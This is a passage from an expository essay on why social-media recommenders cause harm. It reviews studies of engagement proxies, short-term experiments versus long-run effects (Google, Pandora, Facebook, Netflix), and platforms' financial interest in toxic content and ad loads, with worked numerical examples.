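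This fits the theory, but the two Facebook algorithms differ in many other ways. The researchers also used a different question for suggested friends, asking how familiar each person was. Familiarity is a poor measure of wanting someone as a friend, so the lack of a gap for suggested friends is weaker evidence than it looks.

Speed can't be the whole explanation, because some responses that take effort, such as replies, also misreport what people value. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the posts available to 715 American users of X with the values those users professed, such as caring and tradition. The accounts users followed tended to express the users' own values (average correlation 0.30), while the values X's algorithm promoted were slightly negatively correlated with them (−0.15). Users'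 likes and reposts mostly agreed with their values, but their replies were almost uncorrelated with them (0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats).

People often seem to reply in order to argue, so a reply may be a poor signal of what they value. A simple theory of automatic behaviour would predict that replies are a better signal than likes, because they take more effort. X's 2023 weights heavily favoured replies, which could have pulled feeds away from what users cared about. The evidence for this mechanism is thin. The engagement data came from 149 people, replies made up only 6.8% of it, and Epstein and colleagues call for a causal test. Users may also find a post worthwhile even if it clashes with their values, as when someone who prizes kindness wants to read about cruelty.

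### Choosing better weights

If some responses are more misleading than others, a platform can reduce their weight. In their study of signal weights, Milli and colleagues show that the best choice for users depends on two things. One is how faithful a signal is to value, meaning how much more often people give that response to things they value than to things they don't. The other is how noisy the platform's predictions of it are. The best weight for each signal is proportional to

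faithfulness ÷ variance of the prediction

Suppose a survey answer has a faithfulness of 0.8 and its prediction has a variance of 4, because few people answer surveys. A like has a faithfulness of only 0.4, but its prediction has a variance of 1. The formula gives 0.2 for the survey answer and 0.4 for the like, so the less faithful signal should get twice the weight. A platform that gives behaviour more weight than surveys may therefore be doing the best it can for its users with the data it has.

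Milli and colleagues tested the formula on about 70 million links shared on Facebook. They took the "love" reaction as a sign that a user valued a link, and measured the faithfulness of the other five reactions by how closely each was associated with "love". For each month of 2017, they ranked popular links using weights estimated from the month before. Compared with the weights Facebook was using at the time, theirs produced rankings with more user value, less misinformation and better-quality websites.

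The gain in user value is partly circular, because the researchers used love reactions both to set the weights and to measure the results. A love reaction is also just another form of engagement, and people can love a false story. The drop in misinformation is better evidence, because it is based on the verdicts of independent fact-checkers. But the researchers re-ranked old data, so no user saw the new feed. Their result suggests that Facebook could have improved its ranking with information it already had, but not that users would have noticed.

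### How cheap an improvement can be

A better ranking might still reduce engagement on the platform. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, use a model to estimate by how much. In the model, a recommender offers two items at a time, and the user picks the better one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 to everyone on average. Niche items are worth a great deal to a small fraction of users and −1 to the rest. Engagement is how often the user picks an item.

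When niche fans are rare enough, always offering popular items maximises engagement but does not reveal who the fans are. The recommender could instead start with one item of each type and drop the niche one once the user's choices suggest that they don't care for it. If the platform values each period 99% as much as the one before, this lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises average utility by 53.4%. If the platform values only the present, it lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises average utility by 29.3%.

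The trade is so lopsided because engagement counts every pick equally, however much the user enjoys it. With two popular items on offer, users already pick something about 84% of the time, so engagement has little room to grow. Value can still rise a lot, since in the model niche fans value a niche item at 99 when they make up 1% of users. Nearly all of the 53.4% gain in value therefore goes to those few users, and everyone else loses a little while the recommender tests them.

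If real feeds offered trades like this one, it would be hard to blame interest conflict for the lost value. The platform would be giving up a great deal of user value to protect almost no engagement, and even a slight fear of losing customers should be reason enough to change. More likely, the platform would be unaware of the trade or planning over too short a period.

But the result covers only one kind of proxy error. In this model, people always pick what they value most, so they never binge on something they regret, and the loss comes from a recommender that explores too little. Correcting the error has a very different effect on engagement in the two-selves model. Removing all the moreishness from the 19-item feed in the table raises utility from 11 to 20, but it also cuts sessions to 10 items, a loss of 47%. Improvements will probably reduce engagement little where the recommender has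 failed to find something people would love, but much more where it has found something they can't put down. In the second case, an ad-funded platform that discovers its mistake also gains a reason not to correct it.

### Surveys are proxies too

Most of this evidence judges engagement against what people say they value, which is also a proxy. Besides wanting to sound respectable, people may tire of answering questions, and each participant in the Twitter audit answered them for roughly twenty tweets. Asking whether someone wants "tweets like" a given tweet is also vague, because the similarity could be in topic, author or tone.

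Researchers can check some of these worries. The wish to look respectable could strongly affect answers in a study of racial bias, but Agan and colleagues didn't tell participants that race was the subject, and none of the 50 people they asked afterwards had guessed. Participants also rated posts one at a time, so to hide a preference they would have had to keep a mental tally by race across dozens of posts. In the Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks, though they accept that fatigue may still have had some effect.

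A harder problem is that a feed that gives people what they say they want could still be worse for society in some respects. When the Twitter researchers re-ranked each person's tweets by stated preference, the top ten were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because tweets from the other political side had disappeared. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. With only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to promote.

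None of this makes engagement a better measure. Surveys can reveal proxy error despite their flaws, as long as they pick up something about user value that engagement misses. One check is whether ranking by survey answers changes what people do later. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention, meaning that more users keep coming back. That would be hard to explain if the answers were only politeness and noise. Retention is also imperfect, since people return out of habit too, but its flaws differ from those of surveys.

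Kleinberg and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of evidence by asking people how long they want to spend on a platform and comparing the answer with how long they stay. On the moreish feed in the table, the user wants 10 items and consumes 19. The gap is useful for diagnosis but would be a bad target, because a platform could reduce it to zero by driving everyone away.

### What would confirm proxy error

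Proxy error would be confirmed as the cause of a particular harm if a platform adopted a better measure, its users got more value from the feed, and the platform lost little by the change. The gain has to show up on a measure that did not set the new ranking, or the test is circular, as it was with the love reaction. The platform's losses also have to stay small over a long enough period, which shows that it was not gaining much from the harm. Adoption then suggests that the platform had lacked the right information. If it leaves a proven measure unused, that suggests some other obstacle, such as a team whose targets depend on engagement or a loss of revenue that outsiders can't see.

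The record so far only partly meets this standard. According to the same workshop, many platforms have built predicted survey answers into their rankings, and the reported gains in retention suggest that doing so can pay for itself. But engagement still dominates, which Milli and colleagues attribute both to the scarcity of survey answers, which would hold back even a well-meaning platform, and to the pull of advertising revenue. Prediction methods are improving, so scarcity should matter less over time. If platforms learn to predict survey answers well and still give them little weight, proxy error will become a less convincing explanation.

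## Short-term metrics: experiments that end too early

A platform can misjudge its own interests as well as its users'. It wants people to keep coming back for years, but it usually decides whether to adopt a change after testing it for a week or two. A myopic metric covers too short a time to capture later effects. Relying on one is a kind of proxy error that can hurt the platform as well as its users.

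*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants agreed that platforms care most about long-term results but cannot run ordinary tests long enough to see them. A platform with more than ten million monthly users runs at least 10,000 experiments a year, so it can't wait a year for each result.

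Many platforms therefore also keep a holdout group, a set of users who stay on an old version for months or years, to measure long-run effects. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), teams often have 6- to 12-month goals that the platform measures against such a group. Platforms still typically decide whether to launch each change based on one or two weeks of data.

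### How a losing change passes a short test

Suppose a platform adds advertisements to its feed. Revenue per visit rises by 5% at once, but people gradually visit less often, until visits are down by 8%. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If visits fall at that pace, revenue after t months, compared with no change, is

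1.05 × (1 − 0.08 × (1 − 2⁻ᵗ))

| Time since the change | Fall in visits | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 2.2% | +2.7% |
| One month | 4.0% | +0.8% |
| Two months | 6.0% | −1.3% |
| One year | 8.0% | −3.4% |

A platform that judged the change by revenue after two weeks would adopt it. Over the first year, it would earn about 2.4% less than without the change, and its users would find the feed less worth visiting.

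More generally, if a change raises revenue per visit by a fraction g and eventually cuts visits by a fraction L, it pays in the long run only if

L < g/(1 + g)

With g at 5%, the limit is 4.8%. The eventual loss of 8% exceeds this limit, but the 2.2% visible after two weeks does not. If the eventual loss were 3%, the extra ads would be profitable however long the test ran, and a more patient platform would still show them.

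### Google's study of ads blindness

The best-known long-run experiments on this question come from Google's search advertising group. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) studied ads blindness, in which people who have seen poor advertisements become less likely to click on any. Good advertisements make people more likely to click, which Hohnhold and O'Brien call sightedness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, by Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, explains how the team measured these effects.

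An ordinary A/B test mixes two effects. If Google shows more ads, the change to the page immediately affects the number of clicks. Over the following weeks, people may also learn to ignore ads. This learned effect is often much smaller than the immediate one, which also varies with the seasons and with other updates to the system. Google's team found it basically impossible to separate the two by statistical modelling alone.

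The team solved the problem with a two-stage experiment. One group saw extra ads for about three months while another saw the usual number, and then both saw the usual number. Because the pages were now identical, any remaining difference in clicking must have come from what people had learned earlier. The team also ran the same comparison before the extra ads began, to check that the groups started out alike.

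This method gives no results until the extra ads stop, so the team added another group whose members change every day. Each day, Google randomly picks new people from a large pool that otherwise sees the usual page, and shows them the extra ads for that day only. Suppose on day 60 these newcomers click on 5% of the ads, while people who have had the extra ads all along click on 4.5%. Both groups see the same kind of page, so two months of extra ads have made people 10% less likely to click.

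The team tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. In each case, people's willingness to click moved quickly at first and then levelled off, and the rate of learning was roughly the same across all ten.

Three months is still too long to wait for every decision, so the team looked for short-term measures that predicted where the curves would end up. The best predictors were the relevance of the ads people had seen or clicked on and the quality of the pages those ads led to. Each long study gave only one data point, so the team kept its models simple to avoid fitting noise. Google then used the predicted long-term effect to judge new changes. In 2011 it also changed the auction that decides which ads appear, giving more weight to people's satisfaction after they click.

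On smartphones the learned effect was strong, and Google cut the ad load on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for users and the business. They accept that short tests might support the idea that "more ads equals more money", but call the idea misguided in the long term.

This is good evidence of myopia, because Google changed its policy after measuring its own interests over a longer period. One worry is that people dropped out of the experiment if they deleted their cookies, the small browser files Google used to recognise them. The team replies that this is unlikely to explain why ad quality predicts how people's behaviour changes. The study is weaker evidence about user value, since people may lose nothing by clicking on fewer ads.

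### How slowly Pandora's listeners reacted

People may take longer to give up a service than to stop clicking on its ads. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied almost 35 million listeners to Pandora, an internet radio service, over 21 months from June 2014. Pandora randomly assigned some of them to nine groups, which had three, four or six breaks an hour with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. Pandora could not always find an advertiser to fill a slot, so the groups heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour on average.

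In the final month, each additional ad per hour reduced listening by 2.1%. Early in the experiment, a 1% increase in ads cut listening by about 0.02%, but by the end it cut listening by 0.07%. The effect took 12 to 15 months to mostly level off, so a test lasting a month or two could have understated it by a factor of three.

About 40% of the lost listening came from people who stopped using Pandora, and another 42% from people who listened on fewer days. Only 18% came from people listening for less time on the days they used it. A platform that measured only listening time per active day would have missed most of the loss.

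However, an experiment can underestimate the drop in listening threefold and still lead to the right decision. The group with the most ads heard 38% more ads per hour than the control group and listened 2.9% less in the final month, so it still heard about 34% more ads in total. By the formula above, listening would have had to fall by 28% to cancel the gain. This calculation assumes that each ad sells for the same price, which might not hold if Pandora sold many more of them. More ads also led more people to buy Pandora's ad-free subscription. Goli and colleagues had agreed with Pandora's management not to discuss what the results implied for company policy.

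LinkedIn also found that extra ads still raised revenue. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) adapted Google's method, with about a million members in each group that had a fixed spacing between ads. Closer spacing reduced interactions with the feed, but the learned effect on revenue was much smaller than the immediate increase. Most of the learned effects had not levelled off after three months, though, so a longer experiment might have produced a worse result for the extra ads.

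### Nine years without ads on Facebook

Since 2013, Facebook has kept a holdout group that sees almost no advertising, assigning people to it at random when they create an account. In 2022, the group made up 0.5% of all users. That year, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 53,166 users in 13 countries, some from this group and some who saw ads as usual, for *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024).

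They offered each person a randomly chosen sum, from $5 to $100 in the United States and equivalent amounts elsewhere, to stop using Facebook for a month. To encourage honest answers, they acted on 2% of the choices and paid people who then stayed away. The median amount needed to give up Facebook was $31.95 for users without ads and $31.04 for users with ads. Chance could easily explain that difference, and the study was large enough that it would probably have detected a gap of $3.18, or about 10%.

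Ads did reduce the time users spent on Facebook, by 9.4% in the week before the survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that ads may draw people's attention to other sites, and they consider time spent a poor guide to how much ads bother people. In slides with the same title, Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that users with and without ads had held their accounts for similar lengths of time, so there is little sign that ads drove people away.

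The study has limits. The survey appeared in the news feed, so it reached only people who still used Facebook. Five of the seven authors worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, during the research. The study compares normal advertising with almost none, so it can't show what would happen if Facebook doubled its ads. It measures effects at one point, after years of exposure, so it doesn't show how quickly people reacted. It covers only advertising, so it can't show whether Facebook's ranking of ordinary posts harms people.

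### When patience helps users

A platform's focus on long-term revenue helps users only when their reaction to a harm costs the platform more than the harm earns. Google's users reacted to poor ads by clicking on fewer ads, and Google earns money from those clicks. Some Pandora listeners cut back or left, but so few did that the extra ads were probably still profitable. On Facebook, ads reduced the time people spent but had no detectable effect on how much they valued the service. Even if Facebook took a very long-term view, it would therefore have little reason to drop its ads, though this evidence suggests users would not gain much if it did.

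Harms that users feel but do not act on are harder to detect. Someone who regrets the evenings they spend on a video feed may still open it every night, so a longer test that measures only revenue or visits would not reveal their regret.

### Notifications and low-quality posts

Experiments on notifications and content quality relate more directly to recommender harms. The two industry workshops collected several cases in which a platform could compare early and late results.

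| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends some users fewer, more relevant notifications | They use Facebook less | After a year, they use it more than the control group |
| Facebook removes several quality measures from some users' ranking, including one against clickbait | After a month, the number of posts they see is up by about 0.4% | After two years, they are less active than other users |
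| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time is down by 0.5% | After three months, watch time is up |
| Pinterest tests badges, small markers on its app's icon | The number of daily users rises by 7% | The gain shrinks to 2.5% |

A blog post, *Analytics at Meta* (2023), quotes the Facebook data scientists who ran the notifications experiment. They had a hunch that more satisfied users would eventually use the app more, so they kept the experiment going for a year. Visits dropped at first, which is all a standard test would have recorded, but then slowly recovered and ended higher.

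Instagram reduced notifications without even an early loss of engagement. Meta (2022) describes a model that estimates whether a notification will change what a person does, so Instagram can avoid alerting people who would have opened the app anyway. With this model, Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications than with one that predicted clicks. Many of the predicted clicks apparently came from people who would have visited without a notification.

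Facebook's quality experiment is the most relevant to ranking, because a feed with more clickbait looked better for a month and worse after two years. But Facebook withheld the quality measures only from a holdout group and kept them for everyone else, so it was not simply following the one-month numbers.

How often such reversals happen is uncertain. Most participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe thought they were rare, and that published examples exaggerate their frequency because reversals make better stories. They expected reversals mainly in particular areas, including changes to content quality and games that push players too hard to spend money. Another common pattern is that the early gain shrinks but doesn't disappear, as with Pinterest's badges.

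In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the first 14 days of 200 A/B tests at Netflix to predict each test's effect on day 63. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusions as the actual day-63 results about 95% of the time. That figure probably overstates the reliability of short tests, because a change with no clear effect at either date counts as agreement. The predictions identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the day-63 results would have justified launching. Nine weeks is also much shorter than the year or more that Pandora's listeners took to adjust.

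Platforms may also miss the reversals that would help users most. Sigerson and colleagues note that teams tend to stop tests early when the results look clearly bad. A test of a change like Facebook's reduction in notifications, which lowers engagement at first and raises it later, could easily be stopped before the gain appears. Platforms' long experiments therefore overrepresent changes that looked acceptable from the start.

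### Ranking for return visits

Some platforms now try to rank content for retention. Clickbait is less effective at raising retention than at raising clicks, because users decide each time whether to return. But the published systems from 2025 and 2026 mostly measure retention over days or weeks.

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta (*Retentive Relevance*, 2025) asked people who had just been recommended a video how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. They used 63,708 answers from 18 countries to help predict whether each person would come back the next day. The answers raised the accuracy of the predictions from 78% to 83%. Answers about whether the video was worth the person's time did not improve the predictions.

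That second finding matters because "worth your time" is closer to user value than "likely to return". Answers to the two questions were fairly strongly correlated (0.63), so a feed that ranks for return visits will often promote worthwhile videos too. But when the answers differ, a platform that cares about next-day retention has little reason to prefer the worthwhile video. In a 14-day test, ranking partly by predicted answers to the return question raised sessions per user by 0.03% and reduced "not interested" responses by 2.6%.

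Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users, has tested several systems in this way. *SWIM* (2026) reports that a new method of choosing which list of videos to show raised weekly retention by 0.048% in a seven-day experiment. *ConAlign* (2026) reports that a system meant to uncover neglected interests raised the number of daily users by 0.069% in a longer test. It adds that most changes to mature recommenders have negligible or negative effects on long-term engagement. Even a platform of Kuaishou's size has trouble telling such small changes in retention from chance.

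Pinterest ran a two-month test in 2025 with about 12 million users in each group. According to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), ranking that accounted for whether people would return to saved posts increased clicks on those return visits by 0.95% to 1.42%. The increase was larger for visits over seven days than for same-day visits.

A seven-day measure can be myopic even if the platform calls it retention. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform that finds from past tests that people who are active on day 7 are often active on day 60. It could then send a notification every seven days, which would raise activity on day 7 without giving anyone a reason to stay until day 60. A longer horizon would make this trick less useful, but it would also increase the reward a recommender could get by changing what its users want.

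### Testing for myopia

A platform can test whether myopia contributed to a harm by taking two versions of its feed that a short test has already ranked and keeping randomly chosen users on each for a year or more. It should then compare the versions on what the company itself wants, such as total revenue. If the longer experiment reverses the ranking, myopia was a cause. If the harmful version still does better on that measure, a conflict of interest remains.

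The size of the short-run gain suggests which result to expect. In the earlier example, an outrage clip earned 3.6 cents and a how-to video earned 2.0. People shown clips would have to visit 44% less than people shown how-to videos before the clips earned less overall. Few platforms are likely to see a loss that large, so myopia would be an unlikely explanation for showing the clip. If the clip earned only 2% more, a fall in visits of just under 2% would cancel the gain.

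A reversal shows that the platform would gain from changing course, but users might not benefit. The experiment therefore also needs a separate measure of user value, such as the cash offers in the Facebook study.

A test that finds no reversal is harder to interpret. It may have been too short, or the platform may have updated both versions so often that the original difference disappeared. Users' tastes may also have adapted to the harmful version, which would make it look better over time. The platform should at least keep the test running until the gap between the groups stops growing, which took more than a year at Pandora.

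## Interest conflict: revenue from content users would rather not see

If a harmful ranking still earns more after a year, the platform has a reason to keep it, even if it understands its users perfectly. The more the platform would lose by changing the ranking, the stronger that reason is. Economists have estimated this loss by hiding toxic posts or advertisements from randomly chosen people and recording how they used the service afterwards. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and Mateusz Stalinski ran three of these experiments with different co-authors.

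### How profit can rise while value falls

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, express the profit of an ad-funded platform as a sum over its users:

profit = p₁a₁t₁ + p₂a₂t₂ + … + pₙaₙtₙ

For each user, p is the ad price, a is the ad load and t is the time spent, which replaces the number of items seen in the simpler one-user formula. The formula leaves out the cost of running the service. It also has no term for user value, which affects profit only if it changes how long people stay or whether they come.

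The formula adds up everyone's time, so gains from some users can outweigh the loss of others. Suppose ten people each spend 30 minutes a day on a feed, and a new ranking keeps two of them there for an hour but drives one away. Total time rises from 300 minutes to 330. If prices and ad load stay the same, profit rises by 10%, even though one person has quit and two may regret the extra time they spent.

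Profit can also rise at a user's expense when the user makes careful choices throughout. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, point out that people may dislike toxic posts and yet, having seen one, choose to stay longer to answer it. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that t minutes on a feed with h toxic posts are worth

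(10 + 2h)t − t²/2 − 30h

to the user. Each toxic post makes every minute more absorbing, which is the 2h, but seeing it costs the user 30. The user does best by staying for 10 + 2h minutes. Without toxic posts, that means 10 minutes and a value of 50. With one toxic post, it means 12 minutes and a value of 42. The post increases the platform's revenue by 20% and reduces the user's value by 16%, and the user will still come back if the alternative is worth less than 42.

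A platform's interests can conflict with other people's over ads, content and harm to third parties. The platform gains from raising the ad load unless people cut their time enough to cancel the gain. It also gains from content that keeps people on the feed, whether or not they are glad to have seen it. Harm to third parties doesn't enter this calculation, since the target of a hateful post may not even use the service. Evidence of one conflict is weak evidence of the others. Someone who barely notices ads may still hate the posts between them, and a cruel post can harm its target even when the person reading it enjoys it and has no conflict with the platform.

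### What Facebook loses when toxic posts disappear

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested the conflict over content in the toxicity experiment. In July 2022, they recruited 742 users, mostly through Twitter ads, who installed a browser extension on their computers. The recruitment material never mentioned toxicity. For two weeks the extension only recorded what users did. For the next six weeks it also hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen half of them. Text counted as toxic if it scored above 0.3 for toxicity, which roughly means that at least three in ten people would call it toxic.

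The extension hid about 7% of posts, comments and replies, and this cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. The platforms' recommenders did not react, and went on delivering equally toxic material to both groups. The January 2025 version of the paper reports these changes in daily behaviour:

| Measure | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −9.2% | No clear change | −6.8% |
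| Posts and comments delivered, including hidden ones | −23% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Ads delivered | −27% | −5.7% (weak evidence) | Not measured |
| Clicks to open a comment section | −24% | −13% | Not measured |
| Toxicity of what users wrote themselves | −30% | −25% | No clear change |

On Facebook, the number of ads people saw fell three times as much as the time they spent. Facebook places ads between the posts in its feed, and people scrolled through about a quarter fewer posts. The t in the profit formula is therefore better understood as how much of the feed a person scrolls through than as minutes.

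With 27% fewer ads to sell, Facebook would have to charge 37% more for each one to earn the same amount (1/0.73 = 1.37). Advertisers might pay more to appear in a cleaner feed, but there is little evidence that they would pay that much more. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and many advertisers complained about the content near their ads, Twitter's average price per thousand ads fell from $1.75 to $0.68. By 2024 it had risen to $2.23. At Facebook's 2022 price of $6.72 per thousand ads, the missing ads were worth about 65 cents per user over the six weeks, counting only use in a desktop browser.

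Much of the lost time went to competitors. Users spent an estimated total of about 2.3 fewer minutes a day on the three treated platforms, and 1.8 more minutes on 38 related sites where the extension hid nothing, mainly other social media such as Reddit. If only one platform hides toxic content, it may therefore lose revenue to its rivals without much reducing the toxic content its users see each day. Rizzi and Stalinski (2025) add in *Toxic Content and Engagement* that regulation can also push users towards less regulated spaces.

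Engagement might have fallen simply because the extension disturbed a feed that the platform had tuned to hold people's attention. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reply that an earlier Facebook experiment reduced like-minded content without changing the time people spent, and that hiding toxic posts hardly changed the mix of topics in their own study. These are reasonable answers, but a third group that lost the same number of randomly chosen posts would have provided better evidence. The overall effect on engagement is also less certain than the figures for Facebook suggest, and under a more cautious statistical method it is only marginally distinguishable from chance.

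In an experiment with 8 million users in India, Kalra (2025) tested a less careful intervention, replacing the ranking on a TikTok-like platform with a random selection of posts. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27% and use of the platform fell by 35%. The browser extension removed far more toxicity and reduced time on the platform much less, so most of the drop in use in India probably happened because people also lost other things they wanted to see.

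These results show that Facebook had a financial reason to leave toxic posts in the feed in 2022, but establishing whether it acted on that reason would require the company's internal records.

### Whether people are better off without toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 4,120 American adults to find out whether users lost something they valued. Participants practised copying out the text of social media posts, then named the lowest payment they would accept to copy out 100 more. One practice post varied at random. Some participants saw a sentence of racial hatred, and others saw the same sentence with "Mondays" in place of the racial group. A separate group saw either an obscene insult or a polite version of it. A link below the post opened its comments, and all participants knew that clicking it would earn them nothing.

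People who saw a toxic version of a post were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, against an average of 34%. The increase was 9.4 points for the hateful post and 2.8 points for the obscene one, though chance could explain the smaller increase.

People who saw toxic posts did not accept less money to read more, although they should have if people click on what they value. After the hateful post they asked for $0.62 more, on an average of $13.61, and after the obscene one they asked for about the same. They also rated the practice posts as less entertaining when one was hateful (24 out of 100, against 35) and slightly more entertaining when one was obscene (39 against 34). So someone who clicks on a toxic post may have enjoyed it or been appalled by it.

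But the evidence that hateful posts make people worse off is thin. The $0.62 is no longer statistically significant if the researchers leave out the pilot study or count only people who understood all the instructions. Copying out posts for money is also quite unlike reading a feed. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised the paper in May 2026, they kept the main field results, without percentages, and the finding about curiosity in the abstract, but dropped the statement that engagement and welfare are not necessarily aligned.

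*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports contrary evidence from a later experiment, in which 664 people used a similar extension for six weeks on Facebook, X and Reddit. Hiding toxic posts made their mental health worse. An index of anxiety and depression symptoms rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Unlike the earlier experiment, this one included a group for whom the extension hid a matching share of randomly chosen posts, and that group's symptoms did not change.

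Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the extension did harm mainly by weakening social connection. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers and fewer from large accounts, and people who mainly used Reddit, where strangers gather around topics, were hardly affected. Much of what the extension hid may have been friends arguing about things the user cared about. When the researchers could identify which side a hidden toxic political post came from, it was usually the user's own.

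This counts against the claim that platforms profit from toxic posts at the user's expense. If hiding such posts lowers both revenue and the user's wellbeing, the platform and the user both benefit from keeping them. But symptom scores don't fully measure user value, since people can find something worthwhile even if it makes them anxious. The extension also treated a friend's swearing and a stranger's abuse alike. A ranking that demoted only the abuse might leave users better off, and would probably cost the platform less than hiding everything above a threshold.

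The case for a conflict with third parties is stronger because it doesn't depend on how the reader feels. In the 2022 experiment, people who saw fewer toxic posts wrote less toxic posts themselves, though the extension never hid anything they wrote. So other users gained from a change that cost the platforms money. The mental health paper also cites strong evidence that reducing the supply of hateful content online can reduce hate crimes offline. The paper's own results don't contradict that evidence, since its participants saw toxic posts but weren't necessarily the targets.

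### Ads that mislead buyers

Advertising can also harm users through what it persuades them to buy. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that mixes entertainment with ads for one product. The product suits some people and not others, and an ad gives each viewer a good or bad impression of it. Sophisticated users know how often an ad makes an unsuitable product look good. Naive users underestimate how often this happens, perhaps because they don't realise how closely advertisers tailor ads to them.

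Suppose the product suits half of all users. The ad makes a good impression on 60% of the people it suits and 40% of the people it doesn't, but naive users think the second figure is only 20%. After a good impression, a sophisticated user correctly puts the chance that the product suits them at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4), or 60%. A naive user puts it at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. After a bad impression, their estimates are 40% and 33%. Half of all viewers get each impression, so the average estimate stays at 50% among sophisticated users but rises to 54% among naive users.

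In the model, the amount people buy rises in proportion to this belief. Advertising to sophisticated users therefore leaves total sales to them unchanged, because those who buy more make up for those who buy less. Advertising to naive users raises sales, so the firm will pay to reach them. It also raises the price for everyone, including people who never open the app. If each person buys (10 × belief − price) units, production costs nothing, and the half of buyers who are naive all see the ad, the firm's most profitable price rises from $2.50 to about $2.60.

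Acemoglu and colleagues first model a platform that must choose between advertising and a subscription fee. Unless naive users are nearly right about ads, the platform chooses advertising and shows so many ads that sophisticated users stay away. Both groups end up worse off than they would be under a subscription or if the platform did not exist. If the platform can offer both plans, it sells the paid one to sophisticated users and keeps the ad-heavy one for naive users. Competition between platforms doesn't fully solve the problem, because naive users overvalue ads and so are easy to attract with them.

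The paper measures welfare by what people's purchases turn out to be worth to them. A measure based on their choices would miss the harm, because naive users would choose more ads if given the option. In the model, a planner who cared only about users would still show some ads, because ads help people find products that suit them, but would show fewer to naive users.

The paper is theoretical, so it can show that advertising could be worse than subscription, but not how much worse it is on any real platform. The size of the difference depends on how many users are naive and how far ads mislead them, which the model takes as given. The result that firms gain nothing from advertising to sophisticated users also depends on a particular shape of demand, as the paper acknowledges.

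### How little people mind ads

The results of the ad-hiding experiment, by contrast, seem to favour advertising. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited 1,810 American Facebook users in 2024 and recorded their behaviour for six weeks. The extension then hid most ads from one group for six more weeks. This cut the group's ad load by 82%, but their time on Facebook rose by only 6% and the number of posts and comments they saw by 9%. In the main analysis, chance could explain the increase in time. The effects were about the same after nineteen weeks. As in the nine-year holdout experiment, hiding ads made no clear difference to how much people wanted to be paid to give up Facebook for four weeks.

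From these figures, a 1% increase in ad load reduces time spent by about 0.07%. If Facebook raised ad load by 10%, people would spend 0.7% less time there but still see about 9% more ads in total. On these numbers alone, Facebook should keep adding ads. In the paper's model, it can still have reason to stop, because ad prices fall as ads multiply and each person who leaves makes the service less useful to their friends.

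In the model, a platform also shows the most ads to the people who mind them least, and Facebook's ad loads fit this prediction. Ads made up 12.8% of the average user's feed, but two-thirds of the day-to-day variation in that share came from lasting differences between people. Users whom the researchers predicted to be more sensitive to ads had loads nearly two percentage points lower, and people with many friends also saw fewer ads. This is a mild conflict of interest over ads, because Facebook appears to show each person about as many as that person will tolerate.

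For another group, the extension replaced the ads Facebook had chosen for them with the same number of ads meant for other people. Over nineteen weeks, their time on Facebook fell by 13%. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that targeting may benefit users as well as the platform. That is plausible, but naive users in Acemoglu's model are also drawn to targeted ads, so the experiment cannot show whether the ads were helping people or misleading them.

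The team then used its results to simulate an ad-free Facebook with a subscription fee. Profits were about the same as under advertising, but users were worse off, because many would leave rather than pay even a modest fee. If users could choose between ads and a fee, about 17% would pay, and the totals would hardly change.

People's reluctance to pay is partly an assumption of the simulation. It sets the most each person would pay to keep Facebook at 5% of the payment they want for giving it up, based on earlier research on the gap between the two amounts. Someone who wanted $30 to leave for a month would pay at most $1.50 to stay. A higher percentage would make subscriptions more profitable.

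### Why the two comparisons can both be right

The two papers compare advertising with subscription but count different costs, and neither of them lets the platform change its posts.

| Study | What changes | What stays the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity experiment | Toxic posts in the feed | The way the platform earns money | Fewer toxic posts mean less use of Facebook and fewer ads |
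| Acemoglu's model | Ads or subscription, and what people buy as a result | Time on the platform and the entertainment it offers | Advertising leaves users worse off |
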